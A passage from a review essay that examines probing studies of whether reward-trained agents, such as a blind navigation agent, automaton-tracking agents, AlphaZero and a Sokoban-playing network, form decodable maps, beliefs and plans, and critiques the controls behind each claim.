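A test that moves activations along a probe's direction must also move them in random directions for comparison. Zhang found that the further the activations moved along the probe's direction, the more IRIS's predictions changed, with a correlation of at least 0.96, and took this as confirmation that IRIS uses the information the probe decodes. But moving the activations further in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more, and Zhang reports no tests with random directions. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a higher standard. An edit must change the intended information without corrupting the rest, and the network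 must then produce the whole sequence of events that the edit implies. The edit's effects must also differ from those of random edits and of edits aimed at the wrong target.

Even an explicit belief may have little influence on what an agent does. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied models that take images and text as input, on tasks such as finding an object hidden under one of four cups. Before each action, the model writes down which answers are still possible. The simulator calculates the exact probabilities, so the researchers know when the evidence is sufficient. On turns when the evidence was insufficient and the model's own list still had several answers, models committed to one anyway 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and the benchmark. For example, a model might list cups 2 and 4 and then answer "cup 4" without lifting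 either.

Sin and colleagues then trained the models by rewarding them for acting as the exact probabilities warranted. The rate of such premature answers fell to between 0.1% and 2.2%, and average accuracy rose from 29% to 43%. The models' written beliefs did not become consistently more accurate. In a variant that rewarded only the beliefs, one model's accuracy on the training games stayed at about 25%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the models acting better on their beliefs. However, these beliefs are lines of text, and a probe of the activations might have found something different.

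### When a probe finds nothing

A successful probe with good controls shows that the network contains the information, but a failed probe shows only that one decoder, with a certain amount of data, didn't find one variable in one part of the network. The information may be in another layer or in a nonlinear format, or the agent may encode it differently in each environment, so that a probe trained in some environments would fail in new ones. The researcher may also have probed for more than the task requires, such as the agent's exact position in the T-maze, where it needs only the cue.

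Too little data can have the same effect. One of Allchin's automata has 20 states and checks whether barcodes are valid. A network trained directly on the true states failed to learn them properly from 10,000 samples, but learned them perfectly from 104,000.

Allchin's main experiment is an example of a stronger negative result. It trained five agents on each of 153 randomly generated automata and counted the state as missing if average recovery was below 0.5, which happened for 106 automata. The same type of network could represent the state when trained on it directly, so capacity wasn't the problem. A nonlinear probe changed the verdict for only three of the 106, and probing the agents on random sequences instead of their own play left 102 of the 106 below the threshold. Merging states that an optimal controller would never need to tell apart changed no verdicts. Most of the failures were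 on automata like parity, in which no symbol ever brings two different states together, so an agent that loses track of the state can't recover by waiting. The state was missing for 86 of these 103 automata, compared with 20 of the other 50.

This is good evidence that the agents didn't learn the state, but not evidence against the generalisation, because most of them hadn't learned the task either. Only two of the 106 automata had agents that earned at least 85% of the best possible reward. Across all the automata, agents reached that level on 28, and the probe recovered the state in 26 of those. High reward without a decodable state was therefore rare in these small environments, which Allchin selected so that random play would fall well short of the optimum. A negative result counts against the generalisation only if it passes all of Allchin's checks and the agent is good at its task.

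## Do agents rewarded only for reaching a goal build maps?

Wijmans and colleagues' blind navigation agent provides the strongest early evidence that an agent can learn a map from reward alone. Unlike most of Allchin's agents, it is very good at its task, and several of the results include an untrained network as a control. The main finding holds up under scrutiny, but the memory accounts for less of the improvement than one would infer from the best-known numbers, and it may store something more like a route than a floor plan.

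### The agent and its task

In each episode the agent starts at a random place in a house and receives the coordinates of a target, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west of the start. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the target in at most 2,000 steps. At every step it receives its exact position and heading, the target's coordinates, its own last action and, when it is within half a metre of the target, a signal showing the remaining distance. It receives no information about where the walls are, so it can detect one only by trying to move forward and finding that its position has changed less than expected.

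The agent is a three-layer LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Its memory is a list of 3,072 numbers that is cleared before every episode. Wijmans and colleagues trained it for about 2 billion steps in 483 virtual buildings. The reward at each step was the reduction in walking distance to the target, minus a tiny time penalty, and stopping at the target earned 2.5. The simulator measured walking distance around the walls, so the reward depended on the floor plan. But the agent never received the reward as an input, and there was no reward during testing.

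The test consisted of 1,008 episodes in 18 new buildings, with targets up to 30 metres away. The agent reached 95.1% of the targets, with an average path efficiency of 62.9%. Path efficiency is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, and counts as zero when the agent fails. The agent spent most of its time close to walls, although straighter paths would have earned more. Wijmans and colleagues think it did this because it can only locate obstacles by bumping into them. Agents trained in a single house, which could memorise its layout, didn't follow walls.

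The agent is given its position, so the hidden part of the environment state is the layout of the house. As in the T-maze, we should expect the agent's memory to record what still matters for reaching the target, but not everything it has bumped into.

### What the memory contains

To find out how much history the agent needs, Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt its memory at every step from only its last *k* observations. With *k* = 1, it almost never reached the target. Performance kept improving until *k* reached about 1,000 steps, over which the agent travels 89 metres on average. This test may exaggerate the need for memory, because the agent had never trained with such a restriction. Agents trained under a fixed limit did better at that limit, but even those with 256 steps, the longest limit practical to train, fell short of the agent with unlimited history.

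The linear probe for collisions was 98% accurate, and a probe restricted to ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers still reached 96%. The values of those ten numbers form four clusters, one for collisions, one for forward moves that met no obstacle, and two for turns. However, 50% is too low a baseline if collisions are much rarer than clear moves. A probe of an untrained network might also do quite well, because collisions follow from the last action and the change in position, and both reach the network through its inputs. Wijmans and colleagues don't report how well collisions can be predicted from an untrained network.

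A decoder used the agent's memory at the end of an episode to draw a top-down plan of the house, marking each spot within 2.5 metres of the agent's path as free or blocked. Neither the agent nor the decoder had trained in the test houses. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas, divided by the total area they cover together. It averaged 32.5% for the trained agent and 12.5% for an untrained network. If the predicted and true areas are the same size, about half of the prediction is correct at 32.5% and about a fifth at 12.5%.

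Some of this accuracy comes from the decoder, a deep network that learned what houses look like by training on many of them. When the agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a parallel wall that the agent had never touched, forming a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues accept that the agent's memory is necessary for such predictions but not sufficient. A useful control would be to give the decoder a list of the agent's past positions instead of its memory. Every place the agent has stood must be free of obstacles, so a good record of its path already gives part of the map.

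The agent's memory does contain a record of where it has been. Another decoder estimated the agent's position 100 steps earlier with an average error of 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres when it received the memory from a different episode. Its errors were larger for detours in which the agent went out and came back in a rough loop. Wijmans and colleagues marked detours by hand in 216 episodes and found at least one in 62% of them, with an average length of about 8 metres. They conclude that the agent forgets detours because it no longer needs them. This fits the theory, since an agent that has left a dead end must avoid going back in but doesn't need to know its shape. But a decoder that is unsure of the path will tend to guess a smooth one, which would also produce larger errors on loops, so the memory may still contain some of the detour.

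### The memory transplant

Wijmans and colleagues also tested whether another agent could use the memory. After the first agent had reached its target, they copied its final memory into a second agent with the same architecture, which had to reach the same target from the same starting point. The second agent was also blind and learned by the same method, but with a transplanted memory. The test houses were new to both agents, so any information the second agent had about the layout at the start must have come from the first agent's journey.

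The second agent had a path efficiency of 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. Wijmans and colleagues also ran two controls, in which the second agent started with either an empty memory or the memory of an untrained network that had followed the first agent's path. With the trained agent's memory, the second agent beat both controls by about 13 percentage points in path efficiency and 4 points in success rate. Both controls must therefore have had a path efficiency of about 72%, well above the first agent's, even though they had no useful memory of the house.

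Part of the difference arises because the two agents were scored on different sets of episodes. When the first agent failed to reach the target, there was no second trip, so the second agent's average excludes those episodes. The first agent's average counts them as zero. Without them, the first agent's efficiency is 62.9%/0.951, or about 66%.

| Agent | Path efficiency | Gain over the row above |
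|---|---|---|
| First agent, all episodes | 62.9% | |
| First agent, successful episodes only | about 66% | 3 points |
| Second agent, empty or untrained memory | about 72% | 6 points |
| Second agent, trained agent's memory | 85.0% | 13 points |

The 6 points in the third row have no clear explanation. The second agent had its own training run, on trips that the first agent had completed. It also started out facing the way the first agent had faced on arrival, which might hint at the direction of the corridors. The controls had the same advantages, so only the last 13 points are evidence about the memory. Wijmans and colleagues write that the blind agent's memories are "as valuable as having vision", because the best sighted agents reach 84% on their first trip. They are therefore crediting the memory with all 22 points.

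Thirteen points is still a large effect, because the second agent falls 28 points short of perfect efficiency without useful memory, and the transplant removes almost half of that shortfall. The untrained network had the same architecture and followed the same path, but its memory was no more useful than an empty one. The agent must therefore have learned during training to store something that helps with navigation.

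### A map or a remembered route?

The agent may have stored less than a map. It might be able to repeat a trip more efficiently just by remembering that the way round the obstacle is on the left and that the second opening leads nowhere. Wijmans and colleagues give several reasons to think its memory contains more than this.

The transplant helped just as much on the return trip, from the target to the start, so the memory isn't just a list of moves to repeat. The second agent also cut out detours. Wijmans and colleagues measured how far, on average, the first agent's path strayed from the second's, then subtracted how far the second's strayed from the first's. The difference was 0.52 metres with the transplanted memory and 0.21 to 0.23 metres with the controls. Both findings suggest that the memory is more flexible than a recording, though a short list of landmarks along the best route would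 also explain them.

The evidence that the second agent took shortcuts through unexplored space is weaker. On trips where the first agent had been inefficient, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point of the first one's, and 0.55 metres on the return trip (one forward move is 0.25 metres). Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the memory contains inferences about places the first agent never visited, for example that one can cut a room instead of walking along two of its sides. But an agent that heads for the target whenever nothing blocks it would also stray this far from the old path, and there is no figure for the controls.

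A harder test switched off the second agent's position sensor. With only the transplanted memory and its own last action, the agent had to work out its position from its moves, allowing for collisions. It often succeeded when the target was within 5 metres, but the return trip was easier because the agent could make progress by turning round and going straight. It also needed an extra reward during training for facing the right way.

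None of these tests required the second agent to reach a third place in the same house. That would be the most direct way to tell a map from a route between two points, because a map should help much more. Wijmans and colleagues use the word "map" for any spatial representation that supports behaviour such as taking shortcuts. They say that their results don't fully meet John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel's stricter definition of a cognitive map, which requires an animal or agent to reach a goal from any starting place without being told where it is. The blind navigator always receives its position. Its sensor and movements are also free of error, so it never has to work out where it is, which is a large part of mapping for a real robot.

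The results support some of the five senses of "model" better than others. The agent's memory clearly contains information about the layout that an untrained network's memory lacks. A simple decoder can recover collisions from the memory, but recovering the floor plan took a deep network that supplied part of the answer. The agent fails when its memory is too short, which is good evidence that it uses the memory, and the second agent's improvement shows that a similar network can use the layout information stored there. However, Wijmans and colleagues didn't edit the agent's map, for example by adding a wall to see whether the agent would walk around it.

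There is only slight evidence that the agent predicts its future positions. A decoder could estimate the agent's position 10 steps ahead better than chance, but not much further, and it made large errors when the agent was about to turn back. Wijmans and colleagues point out that an agent that foresaw having to turn back wouldn't have taken the path. These decoders also predict only what the agent will do, not what would happen if it did something else.

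According to Georgia Tech, the paper was one of four to win an outstanding paper award at a leading machine learning conference in 2023. Wijmans told the university that the team had trained an agent on a task in a complex environment "and the result was mapping". A safer description is that the agent learned to remember the obstacles and routes relevant to its current trip, and that a decoder can produce a rough map from that memory.

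### Other navigating agents

An earlier study, *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022), shows how much the controls matter. It probed camera-equipped agents in simulated rooms. Some had to reach given coordinates and others had to find an object, such as a bowl. Trained and untrained agents all followed the same routes, which a person had walked while deliberately colliding with things and revisiting places. For the object-finding task, probes of the best agent's memory were much better at predicting whether the spot ahead was free than probes of untrained networks. That memory also contained some record of places already visited. But the agent found its object only 46% of the time, and collisions were hard to decode from any of the networks for this task.

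The agents that navigated to coordinates were far more capable, with success rates of 88% and 93%. Probes could predict free space in every direction from these agents' memories, but also from those of the untrained networks. Dwivedi and colleagues attribute part of this to the sensor that gives the distance and direction of the target. If the distance has just changed, the agent must have moved, so the spot behind it is free. A probe can decode this from traces of the last few inputs, even if the agent has not learned a map.

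They then disabled parts of each network by fixing chosen units at their average values. In one of the coordinate agents, which had 512 units, disabling up to 50 of those most useful for predicting free space had almost no effect on navigation, while disabling six that carried the distance to the target severely impaired it. Other units may have held the same information about free space. Still, the result fits an agent that can see obstacles when it reaches them and would gain little from storing them.

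What an agent stores also seems to depend on its strategy. *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that agents encode landmarks more robustly as they learn to navigate by them, regardless of how often the landmarks appear.

Li and Liu come closest to repeating the transplant. Their agent learned from sparse rewards combined with an evolutionary method, and it sees only the nine cells around it in a 10 × 10 maze. In unseen mazes it reaches the goal 96% of the time. After each success, it returns to the start with its memory intact, and its routes get shorter over repeated attempts. Li and Liu turned each route into a small picture and looked for directions in the agent's memory that varied with features of the picture. The ten best matches all had correlations above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random networks. The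 first few matches were also strong in a random network whose memory was partly constrained to produce particular actions, so some of the similarity comes simply from choosing the moves.

They then took the memory that went with the best route through a maze and injected it into the agent, which settled on a good route in about 50 steps instead of the usual 250 or so. The injected memory still helped when they randomised everything except the dimensions that matched the route, but it stopped helping when they randomised those. Unlike the second blind agent, this one had no special training with injected memories, so the experiment is better evidence that the agent itself uses the information. But the information concerns the agent's own path, so the experiment doesn't show that the memory describes the rest of the maze.

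The most realistic test used a physical robot. In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) trained an agent in simulation and ran 262 episodes in a real building, where it reached about 92% of its targets in the main trials. A probe of the agent's memory recovered a map of the 3-metre square around the robot, and the map matched the building well, even near doors and glass walls. This extends the finding to real sensors, but it is weaker evidence that reward alone produces maps. The agent was also trained to predict the target's position relative to itself, its depth sensors covered much of the mapped area, and the map probe was not tested on an untrained agent.

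Janny and colleagues also found that a linear probe could predict the robot's position over the next six seconds with an average error of 0.77 metres. In simulation, the robot could travel up to 6 metres in that time. But the agent's inputs include its current speed, so assuming that it would keep going in the same direction might also have given a fairly good prediction. Erasing the memory every 30 seconds reduced the success rate from 100% to 85%, and erasing it every 3 seconds reduced it to 75%, because the robot lost track of where it had been and got stuck. (Each figure comes from at most 20 runs.) But unless the researchers erased the memory over the last 2 metres before the target, the robot tended to stop too early and succeeded only 40% of the time.

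Engineers don't assume that training on reward will produce a good map. *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies efficient spatial mapping as a particular difficulty for robots that learn to navigate this way. General ability doesn't guarantee a good map either. In *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (2026), La Malfa, Alon and colleagues asked eleven models that take images and text as input to explore unfamiliar buildings and write down what they found. The eight models with downloadable weights left rooms unvisited in 95% of episodes. Without an external notepad, most models lost track of some of the objects they had seen, especially in larger buildings. This result doesn't contradict the claim that capable navigators keep track of the obstacles that matter to them, because it concerns written maps from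 models with no reported training on this task, most of which explored badly.

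## Do better agents carry more decodable state?

The blind navigator has a record of its surroundings in its memory, but one example doesn't show that capable agents generally need such a record. If they do, agents that are better at a task should usually carry more decodable information about it, whether their advantage comes from longer training, a luckier training run, or a larger network. Several studies have tracked this relationship during training. Fewer have compared separate runs, and most studies of scale concern systems that didn't learn from reward.

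### Memory and return in recurrent agents

During training, Lambrechts and colleagues regularly estimated how much information an agent's memory held about the belief, and compared these estimates with the agent's return, the discounted reward it earned. They trained five types of recurrent network, with four runs of each. These were the LSTM, which the blind navigator also uses; the GRU and MGU, which are simpler relatives of the LSTM; and the BRC and nBRC, which were designed for long-lasting memory. All of them learned action values by Q-learning.

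The researchers estimated the mutual information between memory and belief by training another network to tell real pairs of the two from mismatched pairs. The network's performance gives a lower bound on that information, whatever format the memory uses. For the best agents in the T-maze of length 50, the bound was about 6.5 bits out of a possible 6.67, so the true value can't be much higher.

The other environments were a T-maze of length 100, a T-maze in which 30% of moves go in a random direction, and two versions of Mountain Hike. In Mountain Hike, the agent has to reach a summit but senses only a noisy reading of its altitude. In the varying version, it also doesn't know which way it is facing. The table gives the correlations between information and return for all networks together, followed by the lowest and highest values for a single type of network. (A rank correlation considers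 only the order of the values, not the distances between them.)

| Environment | Linear, all networks | Linear, single types | Rank, all networks | Rank, single types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze, length 50 | 0.82 | 0.73 to 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.40 to 0.78 |
| T-maze, length 100 | 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.46 to 0.71 |
| T-maze, random moves | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.37 to 0.66 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.43 to 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.14 to 0.59 |
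| Varying Mountain Hike | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.23 to 0.69 |

Every correlation is positive. There also seems to be a threshold, because no agent with less than about 5 bits reached the maximum return in the T-mazes without random moves.

That is far more than the one bit an optimal policy needs, probably because accurate action values require the full 6.67 bits. This would also explain why the information kept rising long after the agents began acting optimally, since errors in the values can keep shrinking after the best action stops changing. The threshold is therefore a property of networks trained this way, not a requirement of the maze. Lambrechts and colleagues expect similar results for agents that learn a policy directly, but they didn't test any, and such agents would have less need to store their position.

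The most informative experiment added hidden variables that had no effect on the reward. As training went on, information about the relevant state rose and information about the irrelevant variables fell. The exception was the BRC network with four irrelevant variables, which never earned a high return and whose information about the relevant state didn't rise. The GRU did learn the task, but its memory still held more information about four irrelevant variables than about the maze, so an agent's memory can hold a lot of decodable information that the agent has little use for.

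### What else could produce the correlation?

Most of the points behind these correlations come from the same few networks at different stages of training. Any two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated, so some correlation would appear even if the memory played no part in the improvement. The irrelevant variables are the best evidence that the correlation is not just a by-product of training, because a general increase in what the memory holds would have raised information about them as well as about the relevant variables.

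The agent's behaviour is another possible cause. Lambrechts and colleagues measured information along the paths that each agent chose. An agent that keeps walking into the wall of the first cell visits only two states, one for each layout, so the measured information can't exceed one bit, even if the agent's memory is perfect. For an agent that walks the whole corridor and visits all 102 states, the limit is 6.67 bits. Return and information would then rise together because better agents see more of the maze. To check this, they also measured information for the GRU while the agent moved at random, so that its skill no longer affected where it went. The information still rose during training, though it was lower than on the agent's own paths.

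Pooling different networks can also inflate a correlation. In Varying Mountain Hike, the pooled linear correlation is 0.60, but within four of the five network types it is between 0.30 and 0.45. Much of the pooled correlation therefore arises because some types are better than others at both retaining information and earning reward. A network that retains information well over many steps would do better at both, whether or not it used everything it retained.

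The cleanest comparison would be between runs of the same network at the same stage of training, but Lambrechts and colleagues don't report one, and four runs would be too few to show much. *ALER* (2026) makes a comparison within the same agents. It probed memory agents in a T-maze where extra rules can change which turn the first cue calls for. On one difficult version, probes of the agent's memory decoded the required turn with an accuracy of 0.70 over all episodes and 0.87 over successful episodes only. The agent may fail when it loses track of the required turn, but a probe that only detects the turn the agent is about to take would show the same improvement, because in a successful episode the two turns are the same.

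### Necessary or merely common?

If an agent must track the state to do well, every good agent should have decodable state, but plenty of bad agents may have it too, so the claim doesn't quite predict a correlation between performance and decodability. Allchin's hidden automata show this pattern, as high reward without decodable state was rare.

In one task, a string of symbols had to end with 1000. The probe's accuracy was 62 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common state, so the agents had information about the automaton's state, but they still earned only 41% of the best possible reward. Across all tasks, the rank correlation between the shortfall in reward and the probe's advantage over guessing was only −0.29. Among the nine tasks with the largest shortfalls, that advantage ranged from 3 to 65 points.

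Longer training also had mixed results. Allchin ran a simple training algorithm, A2C, for five times as long as usual. When the symbols had to spell a binary number divisible by three, reward rose from 51% to 95% of the best possible, and the probe's advantage rose from 2 to 34 points. On the parity task, reward stayed at the level of random play and the probe stayed at chance through 30,000 updates. The two measures agree in both cases, but longer training evidently doesn't increase decodable state unless the agent is also learning the task.

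### Optimal agents with different memories

When agents act almost optimally, their competence is a surprisingly poor guide to how they store what they know. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) studied recurrent networks trained on many small tasks drawn from the same family. Ten of their 14 families were prediction problems, but in the other four the agents learned from reward by playing two slot machines. The payout rates changed from one episode to the next, so the agent had to work out within 20 pulls which machine was better. For these tasks, the researchers could calculate the Bayes-optimal strategy, which combines what is known about payout rates in general with the results so far. In all ten training runs, the agents' behaviour became almost indistinguishable from this strategy.

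If each machine either pays out or doesn't, the optimal player only has to remember how many wins and losses each has produced. After 20 pulls there are about a trillion possible histories but only 1,771 sets of counts. Mikulik and colleagues tested whether trained networks make the same reduction. The researchers learned mappings from the network's memory to the optimal player's state and back, then checked whether the mapped states were accurate and led to the same choices. If both mappings work, the network and the optimal player can each simulate the other.

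The mapping from memory to the optimal state worked well. The reverse mapping often gave wrong outputs, and Mikulik and colleagues suspect this is because the networks store more information than they need. For example, a network that predicts coin tosses may be in different memory states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, although both sequences require the same prediction.

In the slot machine tasks, the error in the mapped states was often no lower for trained networks than for untrained ones. An untrained network's memory can preserve the whole history, and the mapping, a neural network with three hidden layers, could compute the counts from it. The agents therefore went from useless to nearly optimal without a clear rise in what this decoder could recover, though a linear probe might have shown one.

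*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to six kinds of task. It compared agents trained on reward alone with agents whose memory learned only by predicting the next observation and reward, while a separate policy network learned from reward. Both kinds of agent came close to the optimal return on the slot machines and most of the other tasks. But the predictive agents' memories were consistently closer to the optimal belief, mainly because the belief determined the memory much more fully. Agents with similar returns can therefore differ in how neatly they represent the same facts.

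The difference began to matter on harder tasks. In one, only one of ten arms is good, and an eleventh arm gives little reward but reveals which one it is. Only the predictive agents learned to give up reward for this information and then use it consistently. In another, the agent must choose between a door hiding a treasure and a door hiding a tiger, and can give up some reward to listen for the tiger first. Kuo and colleagues trained agents in a version where the tiger could move and listening was 70% accurate, then tested them without further training at 80%. The predictive agents scored −15.9 on average, compared with −25.6 for the reward-only agents. A compact belief may help an agent adapt, but the two sets of agents also learned their memories from different signals, so this experiment can't separate the benefit of the belief from other benefits of learning to predict.

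### Chess concepts during AlphaZero's training

The most detailed record of when different information becomes decodable during training comes from AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained linear probes on every layer of its network at many points during a million training steps. The probes predicted human-defined concepts, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, and the scores that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, gives to positions. All the probes used positions from human games, so changes in AlphaZero's own play couldn't affect the results.

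Many concepts became much easier to decode from around 32,000 steps, when the network's choice of moves was also changing quickly. Accuracy for Stockfish's overall score began to rise after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000, with an *R*² above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards. A second training run followed nearly the same course. (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports similar early timing for plan-related concepts in a 2025 study of the puzzle game Sokoban.)

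Some concepts became harder to decode later in training. After about 100,000 steps, probes of the network's later layers grew worse at predicting Stockfish's evaluation of material, meaning the pieces each side has left. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network values material differently from Stockfish. For related concepts, such as threats, they think it may use the information in early layers and then discard it or store it in a nonlinear form. A stronger player may well disagree with the definition that the probe is trained to predict. Among the largest errors in predicting Stockfish's overall score, McGrath and colleagues found 12 positions that the probe rated as better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function doesn't need to account for this because its search will find the capture, but AlphaZero's network does.

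A fixed list of human concepts may also miss some of what the strongest agents encode. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found features in AlphaZero's games that don't occur in human games, and used AlphaZero's training history to help extract new concepts from it. The accuracy of a probe for king safety or pawn structure could level off while the agent was still learning concepts that aren't on the list.

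However, AlphaZero is weak evidence for the claim about control. It sees the whole board, so the probes decoded useful summaries of its input rather than hidden facts. It also has the rules of chess, which it uses to search through future moves, and its network learns to match the search results and predict the winner. AlphaZero is therefore quite different from an agent that must discover from reward alone what to remember.

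### Do larger models carry more?

*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025) probed a robot-control model that takes images and instructions and outputs movements. With 7 billion parameters, the model makes this study seem the most relevant to scale. OpenVLA learned by behavioural cloning, which means imitating recorded demonstrations, and received no reward for succeeding. Its internal states are therefore not evidence about what reward produces, although the abstract describes such models as trained by reinforcement learning and Molinari and colleagues count behavioural cloning as a special case of it.

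The probes predicted how the model's encoding of the scene would change over the next 1 to 30 steps. On the four groups of test tasks, they explained 9% to 18% of the variation over one step and 52% to 67% over 30 steps. Probes of the model's internal activations always did better than probes of its encoded input. This comparison somewhat favours the activations, because their score is the best of several probes, some of which also received the encoded input. The probes predicted only what followed the actions in the recorded episodes, so they don't show that the model can predict the results of other actions.

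To study the effect of computing power, Molinari and colleagues compared the finished model with an early version. In the early version, the encoded input sometimes predicted the change better than the activations did, and they conclude that more training strengthened the world model. Two versions of one model are weak evidence for a trend, especially as they may differ in more than the amount of training. But in versions with extra training on the test tasks, the activations had a smaller advantage over the encoded input than in the general model, even though that training should have made those versions better at the tasks.

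More training can also make probes less accurate on other systems that learn by imitation. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) probed a network trained on records of goal-directed behaviour in a grid world. Linear probes could predict the current subgoal, which the records never stated, but their accuracy fell once the network had trained for more than 100,000 steps.

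*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) compared networks of different depths that learned to reach goals through self-supervision instead of an external reward. In a maze, the 4-layer network gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line, even when a wall was in the way. The 64-layer network gave values that followed the open path. This suggests that the deeper network had learned more about the layout, but value estimates are outputs, and an agent can produce good ones without a separate map.

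Larger agents also tend to gather different experience. In the same paper, a deep and a shallow network learned from data collected by a third network. Both performed badly when the data covered too little of the environment. If deeper agents turn out to have more decodable state, that may be partly because they explored more rather than because of their larger capacity.

Language models show a clear effect of scale, though for a different kind of variable than the state of an environment. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) probed for models' assessments of their own situation, such as whether they were being evaluated. Average accuracy rose from 0.63 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.85 at 14 billion and nearly 1 at 30 billion. Size wasn't the only factor, since a model of comparable size with a different design reached only 0.74. In Allchin's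 small test of language models tracking an automaton, recovery of the state on counting tasks fell sharply as the tasks got longer. For models between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, it was between 0.48 and 0.62 over 8 steps and between 0.13 and 0.25 over 24. Neither study shows whether agents trained on reward track more of their environment as they grow.

### Changing what a probe can decode

Experiments that change an agent's memory might show whether better tracking makes it more competent, which correlations can't. Allchin added a training signal that trained the agent's memory to predict the automaton's true state. The table shows the effect on a task where the symbols must form a binary number divisible by *k*, which takes more tracking as *k* grows. The third column compares the probe's advantage over guessing, with and without the extra signal.

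| *k* | Reward without the signal (best = 1) | Share of decodable state reached without it | Reward gained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 11 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.43 |

Training agents to predict the state helped most where reward alone had taught them least about it. This is much better evidence than a correlation across training, because the researcher chose which agents received the extra training. But this training also gives the network detailed feedback at every step, when otherwise it would learn only at the end whether it had succeeded. In two of the simpler tasks, Allchin instead gave agents extra reward at each step for moving to a more promising state. These agents were never trained to predict the state, but the probe did about as well on them as on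 agents that were. Better feedback can evidently produce decodable state by itself, so it could be the cause of both the decodable state and the skill.

In the *k* = 5 task, Allchin gave agents an extra symbol at each step that revealed the state 10% of the time and was otherwise noise. Agents that only observed the symbol earned 90% of the best possible reward, and agents that also learned to predict it earned 93%. Learning to predict the symbol also raised the probe's advantage over guessing from 38 to 47 points. On episodes much longer than those in training, it raised reward from 61% to 80%. Better tracking may therefore add little reward on episodes of familiar length but much more on longer ones, where errors have more time to build up.

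*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports a change in the opposite direction. Its foraging agents learned from reward and from predicting their own position. Without the prediction task, probes could decode position no better than chance, and the agents foraged less well. The paper attributes the worse foraging to the missing position information. That is plausible, but the prediction task could also have improved other parts of the agents' memory.

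None of these experiments changes decodability alone, and an experiment that did might not affect behaviour. If an engineer scrambled the corridor robot's six probabilities with a reversible code and added a decoder in front of the motors, a linear probe would fail but the robot would move exactly as before. Decodability may still matter during learning, because a simple policy can use information that is easy to decode.

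To test whether control requires the information itself, researchers would have to remove it and leave everything else in place. In the T-maze, they could erase an agent's record of its position but keep the cue. The bit count implies that an agent could still act optimally, however wrong its value estimates became. If a trained agent failed anyway, that would show that this network had come to rely on the position record, even though the task can be solved without it.

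## Do agents trained without a model learn to plan ahead?

Most of the probes described so far decoded facts about the present or the recent past. Decoding a future that the agent has worked out but not yet reached would be stronger evidence of a model, especially if the agent considered more than one future. The best-studied case is an agent that learned to play the puzzle game Sokoban from reward alone. Researchers have found that its memory contains routes for the boxes long before it pushes them, and they have worked out much of how it constructs these routes.

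### A game with no way back

A Sokoban player moves around a small walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. Stepping into a box pushes it one square in the same direction if the square beyond is free. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. Other mistakes are harder to spot, such as pushing a box onto the nearest target when that blocks the only corridor to another box. The player sees the whole board and every move has a fixed effect, so the difficulty lies in working out the consequences of a push before making it.

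The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. To update a square, the network combines the numbers in the 3 × 3 block around it using a small table of weights, called a kernel, that is the same for every square. A summary of the whole board also feeds into each update. Before every move, the network runs through its three layers three times, and each run is called a "tick". It then outputs a move and an estimate of future reward. It is not trained to predict the next board.

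Guez and colleagues found that a DRC solves more levels if it has to stand still for a few steps before starting. This looks like planning, but behaviour alone can't rule out other explanations. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues therefore looked inside a DRC that solved 97.3% of new levels.

### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They guessed that the DRC would store its plan as a map of arrows on the board, and probed for two facts about every square:

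- whether a box will be pushed off the square later in the episode, and in which direction the next one will go
- whether the agent will step onto the square again, and from which direction it will next arrive

For each square, a linear probe chooses between four directions and "never", and the correct answer comes from what the agent went on to do. Because "never" is right for most squares, the researchers scored each answer separately with F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses, and averaged the five scores. The table gives this average for linear probes on the agent's best layer and on the raw board.

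| Fact probed | Squares the probe can read | Agent's memory | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next push of a box | 1 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Next push of a box | 3 × 3 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
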